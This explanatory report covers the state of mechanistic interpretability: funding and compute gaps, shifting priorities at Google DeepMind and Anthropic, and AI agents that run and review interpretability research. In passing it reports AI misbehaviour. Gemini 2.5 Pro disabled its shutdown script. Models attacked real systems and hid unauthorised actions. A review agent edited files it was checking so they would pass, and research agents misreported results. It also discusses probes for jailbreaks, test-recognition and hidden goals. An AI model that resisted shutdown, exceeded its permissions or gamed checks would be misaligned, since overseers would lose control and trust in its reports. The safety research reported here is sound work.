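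In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that the programme fell well short of this. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expected to deepen over time.

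Von Arx's objections matter less for Goodfire's work than for an audit of OpenAI's conduct. Someone who wants to know why a model cheats needs its weights and training data more than its developers' messages. Goodfire's independence is a bigger problem, because it hopes to sell its technology to AI developers and so has a reason to keep OpenAI satisfied. One of OpenAI's main rivals also owns a small stake in Goodfire.

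Using the same tools to find and fix problems creates another difficulty. In his essay, Amodei compares interpretability to the hidden questions in an exam. If developers train a model directly on what an interpretability tool detects, the model may learn to avoid detection while the underlying problem remains. Even when they only adjust training after each finding, some information about the test leaks into the model. Amodei therefore advises great caution about training production models on interpretability signals, and about checking those signals too often during a single training run.

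Goodfire's anti-cheating method trains on a probe's output, and its work at OpenAI will involve repeated rounds of monitoring and correction. Both may improve the models, but OpenAI would then need a different team with different tools for the final check, which adds to the demand for a small group of specialists.

### Public money and academic compute

Goodfire's two rounds raised 22 times the value of the NSF grant for NDIF. Grants and investments buy different things, so the amounts compare only roughly:

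| Money | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's Series A, 2025 | $50 million | Research and the Ember platform |
| Goodfire's Series B, 2026 | $150 million | Research, a new product and partnerships |
| NSF grant for NDIF | $9 million over four years | A national service, its software and training |
| MATS fellowship, 2027 | $43,200, plus housing and food | One person's stipend and compute for up to 12 weeks |

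Governments also employ some researchers directly, such as Joseph Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute.

The gap in compute is easier to estimate. If Goodfire spent only a tenth of its Series B on GPUs, at the $2.50 per hour assumed earlier, it would get

$15,000,000 / $2.50 = 6,000,000 GPU-hours

NDIF's 32 GPUs, running nonstop, provide about 280,000 GPU-hours a year. They would need 21 years to match that, and three quarters of them are older models. NDIF also serves researchers across the country, while Goodfire can decide from day to day how to use its own machines.

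University groups also have their own hardware, but the amount varies widely. A group with high-end GPUs can run most of the experiments described so far, but it does not have enough compute to train a full set of sparse autoencoders for a large model.

### Hiring from universities, and from one another

Goodfire says its team includes "professors on leave" and founding members of interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Glein, Tu and Sirenko, writing for DFJ Growth, a Goodfire investor, say its researchers came from places including Stanford and Harvard. They name Tom McGrath, Cammarata and Lee Sharkey, lead author on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

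These descriptions show that some academics have moved, but not how many, or whether universities have replaced them. Companies and investors advertise their most impressive hires on their pages. The descriptions also show researchers moving between companies. Olah worked at Google and OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic, and Cammarata moved from OpenAI to Goodfire. These moves change who benefits from a researcher's work but don't make the field smaller.

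When a professor leaves, the field can end up smaller, because professors supervise doctoral students and mentors are already scarce. But a professor on leave may come back, and senior staff at companies, such as Nanda, also train people.

Researchers who want to study the most capable models may leave universities as much for access as for better pay. At Goodfire, a researcher can now examine an OpenAI model while it is still in training, which no university can offer on its own. A better-funded grant scheme could raise academic salaries but could not provide this access.

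### Who can check what companies report

Outsiders can check a company's methods, as they did with the Jacobian lens, but it is harder for them to check its findings about a particular closed model. Amodei's essay describes how one of Anthropic's models worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas, using features for "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" in turn. Outsiders could look for the same steps in an open-weight model. Finding them would make Anthropic's account more plausible, but would not confirm that the company had described its own model correctly.

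Safety evaluators have faced the same limit. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, notes that outside evaluations have mostly used external interfaces, which give no access to activations. The paper recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

OpenAI's first assessments are shorter than that. Transluce's lasts six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Researchers with inside access may still have too little time to use it. Mother Jones reported that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents.

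Researchers can check each other's work much better when it uses fully open models. In September 2026 the non-profit research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's models to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and test ways of correcting it. Other researchers can repeat the analysis because Ai2 had published the whole post-training process, which they could not do if the weights were open but the training data was secret.

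Companies have given outsiders a great deal, including paid fellowships, Gemma Scope and trained natural language autoencoders. The released tools make academic research cheaper and let outsiders find flaws in the companies' methods, but they don't let a university test a claim about the internals of Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

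## Google DeepMind and Anthropic: changes in what the largest teams work on

The companies that employ many of the field's researchers also decide what those researchers work on. In 2025 and 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on urgent safety problems. Google DeepMind's team moved first, after its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than linear probes, which take far less compute to train, at a task that should have suited SAEs.

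### SAEs against linear probes

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It measured progress by how accurately an SAE could copy a model's activations using a given number of features, and several new designs improved on this measure. But nobody knew how accurate a copy had to be before it was useful. Nanda later said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year. His team then began testing SAEs on practical tasks.

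The main test in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, even when the user tried a jailbreak, a wording designed to get round a model's refusals. The researchers trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, since people keep inventing new ones.

The baseline was a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation x by a learned weight, adds up the products and an offset b, and turns the total into a probability that the prompt is harmful:

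p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

For the SAE version, the researchers used the SAE to turn the activation into features, then trained the probe on only a few of them. They expected this to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary probe can use thousands of numbers, so it may pick up coincidences in the training examples, such as a phrase that one jailbreak happens to use. A probe with only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to do that.

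The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to make basic SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

One task is not much evidence, but a broader comparison came out the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes under difficult conditions, for instance with very few training examples or with some wrongly labelled. SAE probes won on some individual datasets. To find out whether that was any use in practice, the researchers compared a toolkit that included SAE probes with one that contained only ordinary methods. They could not build a combination with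 SAEs that was consistently better. (Nanda was a co-author, so the two studies aren't fully independent.)

The same researchers also tried using SAEs to spot poor datasets and misleading correlations. They had wanted SAEs to outperform simpler methods, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared once they had worked hard enough on a simple alternative. This suggests that some earlier successes may have come from weak baselines, since finding a strong baseline takes time and people prefer to put that time into the new method.

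Both studies tested whether SAEs help detect a concept that the researcher has already chosen. Nanda's team still rates SAEs highly for finding things that nobody thought to look for. Researchers have used them, for example, to discover that a model represents whether it knows facts about a particular person. SAEs also helped researchers find a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model, though a semantic search through the training data also did well in that study.

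### What a probe costs

A linear probe on the 3,584 activations that Gemma 2 9B computes for each token has 3,584 weights and one offset. An SAE with 16,384 features for the same activations has an encoder and a decoder, which together contain

2 × 3,584 × 16,384 ≈ 117 million

parameters, about 33,000 times as many.

The gap in training compute is similar. Running Gemma 2 9B over 1,000 labelled prompts of 100 tokens each takes about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP, or less than five seconds at the GPU speed assumed earlier, and a laptop can fit the probe. Gemma Scope's smallest SAEs needed 4 billion training tokens. Running the model over that much text and training one SAE on the resulting activations takes about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 52 GPU-hours or $130.

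At that price, a single SAE isn't expensive, and it supplies thousands of features, whereas each concept needs its own probe. A team would have to train about 40,000 probes to use as much compute as one SAE takes. People's time matters more than compute, because somebody has to collect labelled examples for each probe. If the harmful examples happen to be longer than the harmless ones, the probe may detect length instead of harm.

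Outside researchers can download Google DeepMind's SAEs for free, so for them the negative results show a drawback in performance on this task, but not in cost.

Once trained, both tools take little compute to run. Gemma 2 9B needs about 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token. A probe adds roughly 7,000 FLOP, and the SAE's encoder adds 117 million, which is less than 1 percent of the model's own compute. Having a second model of the same size read every token would double the compute. A company can therefore run probes on all of its traffic and reserve checks that need more compute for the conversations the probes flag.

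### Choosing problems at Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, writing that the team had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" as its main goal over the past year. Nanda had already lost confidence in that goal. Wiblin introduced his interview with Nanda that year by warning that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The team thinks that complete understanding remains far off, that powerful AI may arrive fairly soon, and that partial understanding has already been useful. It doesn't claim that full reverse engineering is useless or that everyone should stop pursuing it.

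The team now chooses problems by comparative advantage, looking for those where people with interpretability skills can add more than other safety researchers could. Interpretability researchers know how to read and change activations, and they have practice in investigating strange behaviour in depth and ruling out rival explanations. For instance, if a model put a security flaw into its developer's monitoring code, the developer would need to know whether the model was sabotaging the code or had made a mistake. An interpretability researcher could help to settle that, with or without looking at activations.

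The team checks its progress with proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's models and stand in for goals researchers can't test yet. If the goal is to stop future models from recognising safety tests, a reasonable proxy is to suppress that recognition in a current model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the subtraction described earlier, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time instead of never. SAEs did no better on this task than the simple subtraction, despite all the work that had gone into them.

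A proxy can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that only detects a model writing "I should lie now" could score very well on a test set and still miss less obvious lies. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore recommends regularly asking how the proxy task might differ from the real goal. By this standard, how accurately an SAE copies a model's activations was a poor proxy from the start, because no one could say what improving it would lead to.

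The third rule is to try simple methods first. Nanda's team learned this partly from a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems at a command line and was warned in its instructions that it would be shut down once it asked for the next problem. In what looks like self-preservation, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown.

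Applying interpretability tools to a model of that size would have been expensive, so the researchers first read its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about which instruction mattered more, since it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini complied every time, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

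Nanda and his co-authors acknowledge that work like this isn't mechanistic interpretability, but that doesn't much concern them. Any researcher who can send prompts to Gemini could have done it. They point out that simple techniques particularly suit people outside the AI companies because such techniques tend to need less compute and engineering.

But the post is less encouraging about small models. For open-ended exploration, it recommends settings that resemble future systems and excludes toy models and GPT-2 small because their quirks may not carry over elsewhere. Projects that use them need a stronger justification. The team also tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working, and to drop it if it isn't. That is easier for people with engineers and hardware than for a student who may spend those two weeks getting a large model to run.

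### Anthropic's priorities a year later

Anthropic's team made a similar announcement on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards work that could help safety staff immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That range ends in mid-2028, so some of the work could arrive too late for Amodei's target of detecting most model problems by 2027.

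Google DeepMind's team wrote at length about disappointing results. Lindsey puts more weight on demand. Safety researchers have relied heavily on reading what models write while they reason, but that writing is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, someone will have to monitor them.

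The other pressure comes from real incidents. Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic then has to work out why and explain it publicly in terms outsiders can follow. Lindsey's team has put considerable effort into these investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

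The team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without NLAs, and could succeed without access to the model's training data, which a semantic search would have needed.

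Methods with near-term uses can still require a lot of compute. Writing one NLA description with a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 10^13 FLOP, as estimated earlier. Running a linear probe on the same activation takes about 10^4 FLOP, a billion times less. An NLA description might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to train a probe for, but Anthropic could not run an NLA on every token that Claude writes.

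Lindsey's team also works differently from Nanda's. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey starts from an odd behaviour or an interesting question and tries whatever comes to mind until he understands what is happening. He finds objective tasks useful as a check at the end but is wary of letting them guide the research. Nanda and his co-authors admire the results but warn that most readers shouldn't expect equally good results from working the same way.

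In the same week, Anthropic announced a larger move. It was shifting more than 100 people to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models, in addition to dozens it had already moved (Mathur, 2026, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). McAleese had put Anthropic's entire interpretability staff at 40 in 2025. Mathur doesn't say how many of the reassigned people will work on interpretability. Still, a company that can reassign 100 engineers in a few weeks can relieve a shortage of engineers far faster than a training programme could, although the new arrivals will need supervision from existing staff.

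### Do poor results explain the small workforce?

Some sceptics think mechanistic interpretability has produced too little to justify adding people, which the discussion of shortages so far has assumed is worthwhile. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of effort had given little insight into how AI systems behave. They thought this was predictable, because large networks are complex systems that cannot be reduced to a few simple parts.

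Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly when most people "pivot quietly". He wrote that he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems and that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". Astral Codex Ten gives a similar account of the disappointment. Different teams extracting features from the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could be active on text unrelated to religion.

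Poor results don't explain the field's size well, because it grew from a handful of people to hundreds during the years when, according to the sceptics, it was achieving little. Hendrycks himself complained that the approach had been "so dominant for years". Poor results are a better argument against adding more people now, and mainly against adding them to the kinds of work that did badly. The negative results on SAEs, for example, don't count against probes, which are also a way of studying a model's internals and did extremely well.

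Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, replied to the change at Google DeepMind in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks full understanding is still worth pursuing and that researchers are getting closer to it, since the circuits they find have become simpler and more faithful to the model. Understanding the mechanism would help most when behaviour alone can't distinguish two explanations, for example when a scheming model acts exactly like one that isn't scheming. But the evidence for progress comes largely from models with a few layers.

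Newer evidence for the ambitious side came from Goodfire in October 2026. Nick Cammarata claimed that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons in large models are interpretable as they are. From preliminary checks of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. If he is right, researchers could avoid much of the cost of training SAEs by labeling the model's own neurons instead.

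Some OpenAI staff called it a historic result. Interpretability researchers, including Gao, were much calmer. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi judged it good work that some people had oversold, and noted that the 90 percent was not comparable with the much lower figure people were citing alongside it. Knowing what each neuron responds to would also not explain how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

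A complete explanation would be most valuable if it could prove that a model is safe, but such proofs are still a long way off. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove how much the features an SAE finds in a sentence can change when words are replaced with synonyms. For one layer of GPT-2, only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. Part of the reason is that GPT-2 itself is fragile. Its predicted next word changes for 21 percent of single-synonym replacements. Ladner and Althoff's proof methods can't yet handle a whole model, so they worked one layer at a time, on models of up to about 2 billion parameters. These results support the sceptics on guarantees, but have little bearing on Nanda's or Lindsey's current work, which needs only evidence about particular incidents.

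Others accept that understanding is the right aim but object to how the pragmatic researchers measure it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then have to compete with methods that skip it, so only projects that beat a baseline survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The objection has some merit, because the first accurate description of a mechanism may not improve any score. But the SAE researchers had no such baseline test through early 2024, and by their own account they learned little about whether the method worked.

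### Cheaper methods, more capable models

Researchers who want to detect a concept they can already name now need fewer resources. They need labelled examples and a probe, but no longer have a strong reason to train an SAE first. The Gemini study showed that researchers without access to a model's weights can also do more than they might have thought.

Many of the questions that Nanda and Lindsey now care about arise only in models that reason at length, act on their own or recognise tests, and these models take more computing power to study. Keeping Kimi K2.5 loaded at two bytes per parameter takes 25 GPUs, or $45,000 a month at the price assumed earlier, no matter how small the probe is. A university group can share that cost through a service like NDIF or use a smaller reasoning model.

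Even simple methods use more compute on a model that reasons. To find the sentence that decided an answer, a researcher can cut the reasoning off after each sentence, have the model finish it 100 times, and compare the answers. For reasoning of 100 sentences, with continuations that average 1,000 tokens, the model has to write

100 × 100 × 1,000 = 10,000,000 tokens

For a model with 32 billion parameters, that takes about 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP for a single prompt, nearly 13,000 times as much as the whole patching sweep over GPT-2 small. One GPU would need 27 minutes at full speed, though text generation usually runs well below that. A student could still do this for a few prompts, but probably not for thousands.

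Investigating an incident inside Anthropic or OpenAI requires access to the company's own model and records, so the change in priorities means most researchers cannot do some of the most urgent work.

It is harder to tell whether long-term research is now short of people. Some readers of the Google DeepMind post feared it would be. One argued that the most important scientific discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful, and asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had only considered projects likely to be useful within ten years. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. Nanda's team allowed that the first reader might be right, and said its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. The team wants part of the field to keep doing undirected research, but expects too many people to choose it anyway because researchers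 enjoy it.

At the end of 2025, reverse engineering had about three times the staff of the pragmatic agenda, which supported that expectation. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* names Olah, Gao and several university professors among the people doing it. Anthropic's shift has probably changed the balance since then, because the company was the largest employer of people trying to understand whole models. It has not dropped that work entirely and was still publishing research on SAEs in June 2026.

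Long-term research on frontier models therefore looks more at risk than long-term research in general. With a supervisor's agreement, a doctoral student can still spend four years cheaply studying circuits in a small open-weight model. Far fewer people are able to spend years studying how a model like Claude works, and their employers now want answers within 18 months. Nanda also trains many of the field's newcomers, so his team's preference for short, testable projects is likely to influence people who never work at Google DeepMind.

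## AI research agents: can machines supply the missing labour?

An AI research agent is a language model that repeatedly plans an experiment, writes and runs the code, reads the result and decides what to try next. If agents could do interpretability research, the field would depend less on its few hundred people. How much labour they could save depends on which tasks take researchers the most time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Software already does much of the first step. Anthropic's work on circuit tracing gives an idea of how much human time the other two take.

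### The hours in one attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model's features combine to produce one word of its output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the output of Haiku's neurons. For each prompt, they then computed an attribution graph. Its nodes are mostly the features active on that prompt, and an edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

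A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active s is, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can see how much each earlier feature contributed. The method copies the original model's attention patterns, so a graph can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and from there a person does most of the work:

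1. Read the passages that activate each important feature, and label it. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but found human ones more reliable.
2. Group features that play the same part into a "supernode". On a prompt about the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D matters. The team tried several ways to automate the grouping, and none was good enough.
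3. Trace the main paths and draw a simplified diagram.
4. Test the diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

The last step matters because the transcoder is an imperfect copy. When the team replaced a smaller model's neurons with its best transcoder for that model, the most likely next word stayed the same only half the time on a test set that left out easy predictions.

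The tests supported the diagram for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, Haiku output other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it output "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

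An experienced reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, before testing. Anthropic put the total at a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the failures took as long as the successes, each success took four to eight hours on average before testing, including the failed attempts.

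These readers had built the tool, so a newcomer would be slower. Each graph also covers only one output token, so reading the graphs for a 1,000-token answer would take one person six months to a year of full-time work. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced an open-source library that lets outsiders make graphs of open-weight models, but someone still has to read them.

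### Automatic labels and automatic circuits

Researchers have been trying to automate parts of this work for years. In 2023, an OpenAI team that included Leo Gao and Nick Cammarata used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2. Researchers later labelled SAE features in much the same way. As *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* points out, people still choose the experiments and the model only analyses the results. If two labels fit the examples equally well, the model cannot run another test to choose between them.

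Automated circuit discovery (ACDC), also from 2023, handles a different task, finding the circuit itself. Its lead author, Arthur Conmy, had helped Wang find the name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small by hand. ACDC treats the model as a graph of connected components. It intervenes on each connection in turn, measures how much the output changes, and removes the connection if the change is small. The remaining connections are the proposed circuit. Later methods, such as the one Tigges and colleagues used on Pythia, take less compute.

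Automatic methods did well in Miller's tests on compiled transformers, but they start from scratch on each new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this by using reinforcement learning to train a single pruning agent on many behaviours, rewarding it for circuits that behave like the full model. The agent could then find circuits for behaviours not included in its training.

None of these circuit-finding methods explains what it finds. ACDC can identify an attention head that matters, but a researcher still has to work out that the head copies names.

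### Agents that explain a circuit

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested whether an agent could do that. The system, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a circuit's components and 20 example prompts. It could patch activations, inspect attention and write new prompts. For each component, it proposed three to five hypotheses and ran experiments, repeating this until it settled on an answer. It used 14 tool calls on average.

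The agent's explanations of six published circuits were fairly close to the experts', though they usually didn't match them fully. But a much simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single step, did about as well.

Claude may also have already known some of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the name-prediction circuit without running any experiments, it listed specific heads and their functions. To test whether it was relying on memory, they mixed the experimental results with shuffled versions of the same results. Claude's accuracy fell substantially only once more than 70 percent of the mixture was shuffled. The fall shows that Claude was using the evidence, but its accuracy could have held steady until then because it remembered the answers or because patterns were still visible through the noise.

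The published explanations are also an imperfect standard for judging the agent's answers. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in a Pythia model a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently find that behaviour. *Pitfalls* reports a follow-up check on 150 ordinary passages, in which the head attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time.

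Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided both problems by using 84 small transformers that implement known programs, such as counting or sorting. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times. They ran it with four language models:

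| Language model | Correct role for each component | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran without error | Soundness of test plans (out of 2) | API cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 | $0.92 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 | None (run on own GPUs) |

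The scores for roles are less impressive than they look, because there were only five roles to choose from and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44 percent of the time. The circuits were also small, averaging two components.

The three commercial models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but its code failed nearly half the time. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests often left part of the hypothesis untested. In one task, an attention head averaged a signal over all earlier positions. An agent proposed that the head computed a running fraction by attending mainly to certain tokens, and planned to test this by removing the head's contribution. This test could show that the head mattered, but not how it worked.

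Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. Claude explained eight of its ten components correctly and two partly. One component was a head that carries information about the third number. Claude first thought this head was an important route, but removing it had no effect. Claude then proposed that it was a backup, and confirmed this by also removing two other heads. Wang's team had found the same kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small.

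Gemini, the best model at describing whole tasks in the small transformers, got only one of the ten Llama components right and seven wrong. It often mistook a component for a cause because the component's output pointed towards the correct answer. Ten components are a small sample, but the reversal is large enough that success at explaining toy circuits is poor evidence of skill on real ones.

Other groups have given agents more of the work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that chooses which features to study and refines their explanations. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of using agents for interpretability experiments. The company found that experiments need different tools from ordinary software development, and released a package that lets agents work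 in notebooks, which keep code and results together.

### Three checks on an agent's research

Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues used Goodfire's notebook tool to build an agent that reviews research instead of producing it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe this agent, MechEvalAgent. It reads a project's plan, code, data and report, and makes three checks:

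- **Coherence:** does the code carry out the plan, and do the results support the conclusions?
- **Reproducibility:** does the code run, and does an independent attempt give the same results? The agent making the attempt can't read the original report, so it can't copy the answers.
- **Generalisability:** do the findings hold for a new model, new data or a related task?

The team tried it on 30 projects, 20 produced by agents and ten written by people. Half of the agents' projects tested hypotheses from published papers, and the other half investigated open questions. Over 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed at least one coherence check.

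Some failures would have been hard to spot from the report. In a project on how a model predicts acronyms, the agent calculated its main score, 0.66, on only the first 20 examples and did not mention this. Rerunning it on the full dataset gave 0.72. In another project, on the name-prediction circuit, an agent concluded that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance. The human-written projects had problems too. One repository lacked the code for two experiments reported in the paper.

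MechEvalAgent agreed more than 80 percent of the time with three human experts who reviewed the same projects using the same checklists. Agreement fell to about 45 percent when the researchers stopped it from running code. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that people found and reported 51 others. If all 51 were real, people found 63 percent of the 138 total failures and the agent found 86 percent.

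That comparison probably makes the agent look better than it is. Bai and colleagues ran the agent three times on each project and counted a failure if any run reported one, whereas only one person reviewed each project. The reviewers were also co-authors of the paper. They rated the agent's judgements at more than 4.7 out of 5, but they rated only one of the three runs.

In early runs, MechEvalAgent also sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. The team restricted its access to the files and tracked every change.

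### Has the shortage moved to review?

In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) argued that the main difficulty was no longer getting agents to run experiments but "reviewing and trusting them". He called interpretability a dream problem for agents, because its experiments need only a model and some compute, and researchers can test many of its claims by intervening on the model.

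A comparison in Khan's paper supports him well. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, 31 of the small transformers but not HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the whole task correctly just as often as HyVE running on the same model, so someone who checked only the answers would have missed that it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

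Agents still have trouble running experiments, however. GPT-5.4's code failed about half the time, and both circuit-explaining systems started with a circuit that somebody else had found. Agents are best at the skills that Nanda says people learn within hours or days, such as writing and debugging experiments. None of these studies tested whether agents can choose a worthwhile question, the skill he says people take longest to learn.

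The shortage of people to supervise and review research predates AI agents. MATS's interviews found too few people able to supervise junior researchers, and peer review was already under strain, with submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rising from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. Agents add to the demand for senior researchers, because an agent that does a junior researcher's work also takes up some of a senior researcher's time, much as a new recruit would.

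Automatic review can save part of that time. Bai's reviewers spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, and often more than three on those written by people. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a person's. It is well suited to the tedious checks that reviewers skip, such as whether the code runs and reproduces the reported numbers. People were better at some kinds of interpretation. In one project, only the human reviewer noticed that a figure presented as an average over several tasks came from a single translation task.

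But someone also has to evaluate the automated evaluators, and Tan acknowledged that his group did not know how to do this for MechEvalAgent. Using one language model to review another's work is also risky because models can favour text they wrote themselves. Khan and colleagues had two different models score HyVE's explanations and kept the lower score. They also compared a sample of the scores with human ratings, which took people's time.

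### What an agent costs

Agents themselves are cheap at this scale. HyVE's most expensive run, with Claude, cost $147.55 for all 84 circuits. Running Qwen took about 10 GPU-hours, or $25 at the price assumed earlier. That is about 30 cents a circuit, not much less than Gemini cost, and Qwen's explanations were far worse.

A MATS fellow's stipend works out to $40 an hour. At that rate, a 2.2-hour project review costs $88, 50 times as much as explaining one circuit with Claude. Reviewing a two-component circuit takes less time than reviewing a whole project, so the true ratio is smaller, but human time is clearly the larger expense.

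The cost of using an agent grows with the size of the model under study. HyVE cost about 90 cents per component with Claude. At that rate, explaining the 26 heads of the name-prediction circuit would cost $24, and explaining all 16,128 heads of Llama 405B for a single task would cost about $14,600, though a researcher would normally narrow down the heads first. Llama 405B also has to stay loaded while the agent runs, which costs $40 an hour on sixteen GPUs. Half an hour of this costs more than ten times HyVE's cost for a circuit.

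Agents could therefore narrow the gap between rich and poor groups in research on small models. A student pays the same API prices as a company, and a MATS fellow's $24,000 compute budget would cover more than 13,000 circuits of the size Khan's team studied. On large models, well-funded groups keep their advantage because they can afford to keep the models loaded and run many agents at once. AI companies can also use their own models as agents before anyone else has access to them. Well-funded groups also employ more of the experienced researchers who can tell whether an agent's result is right.
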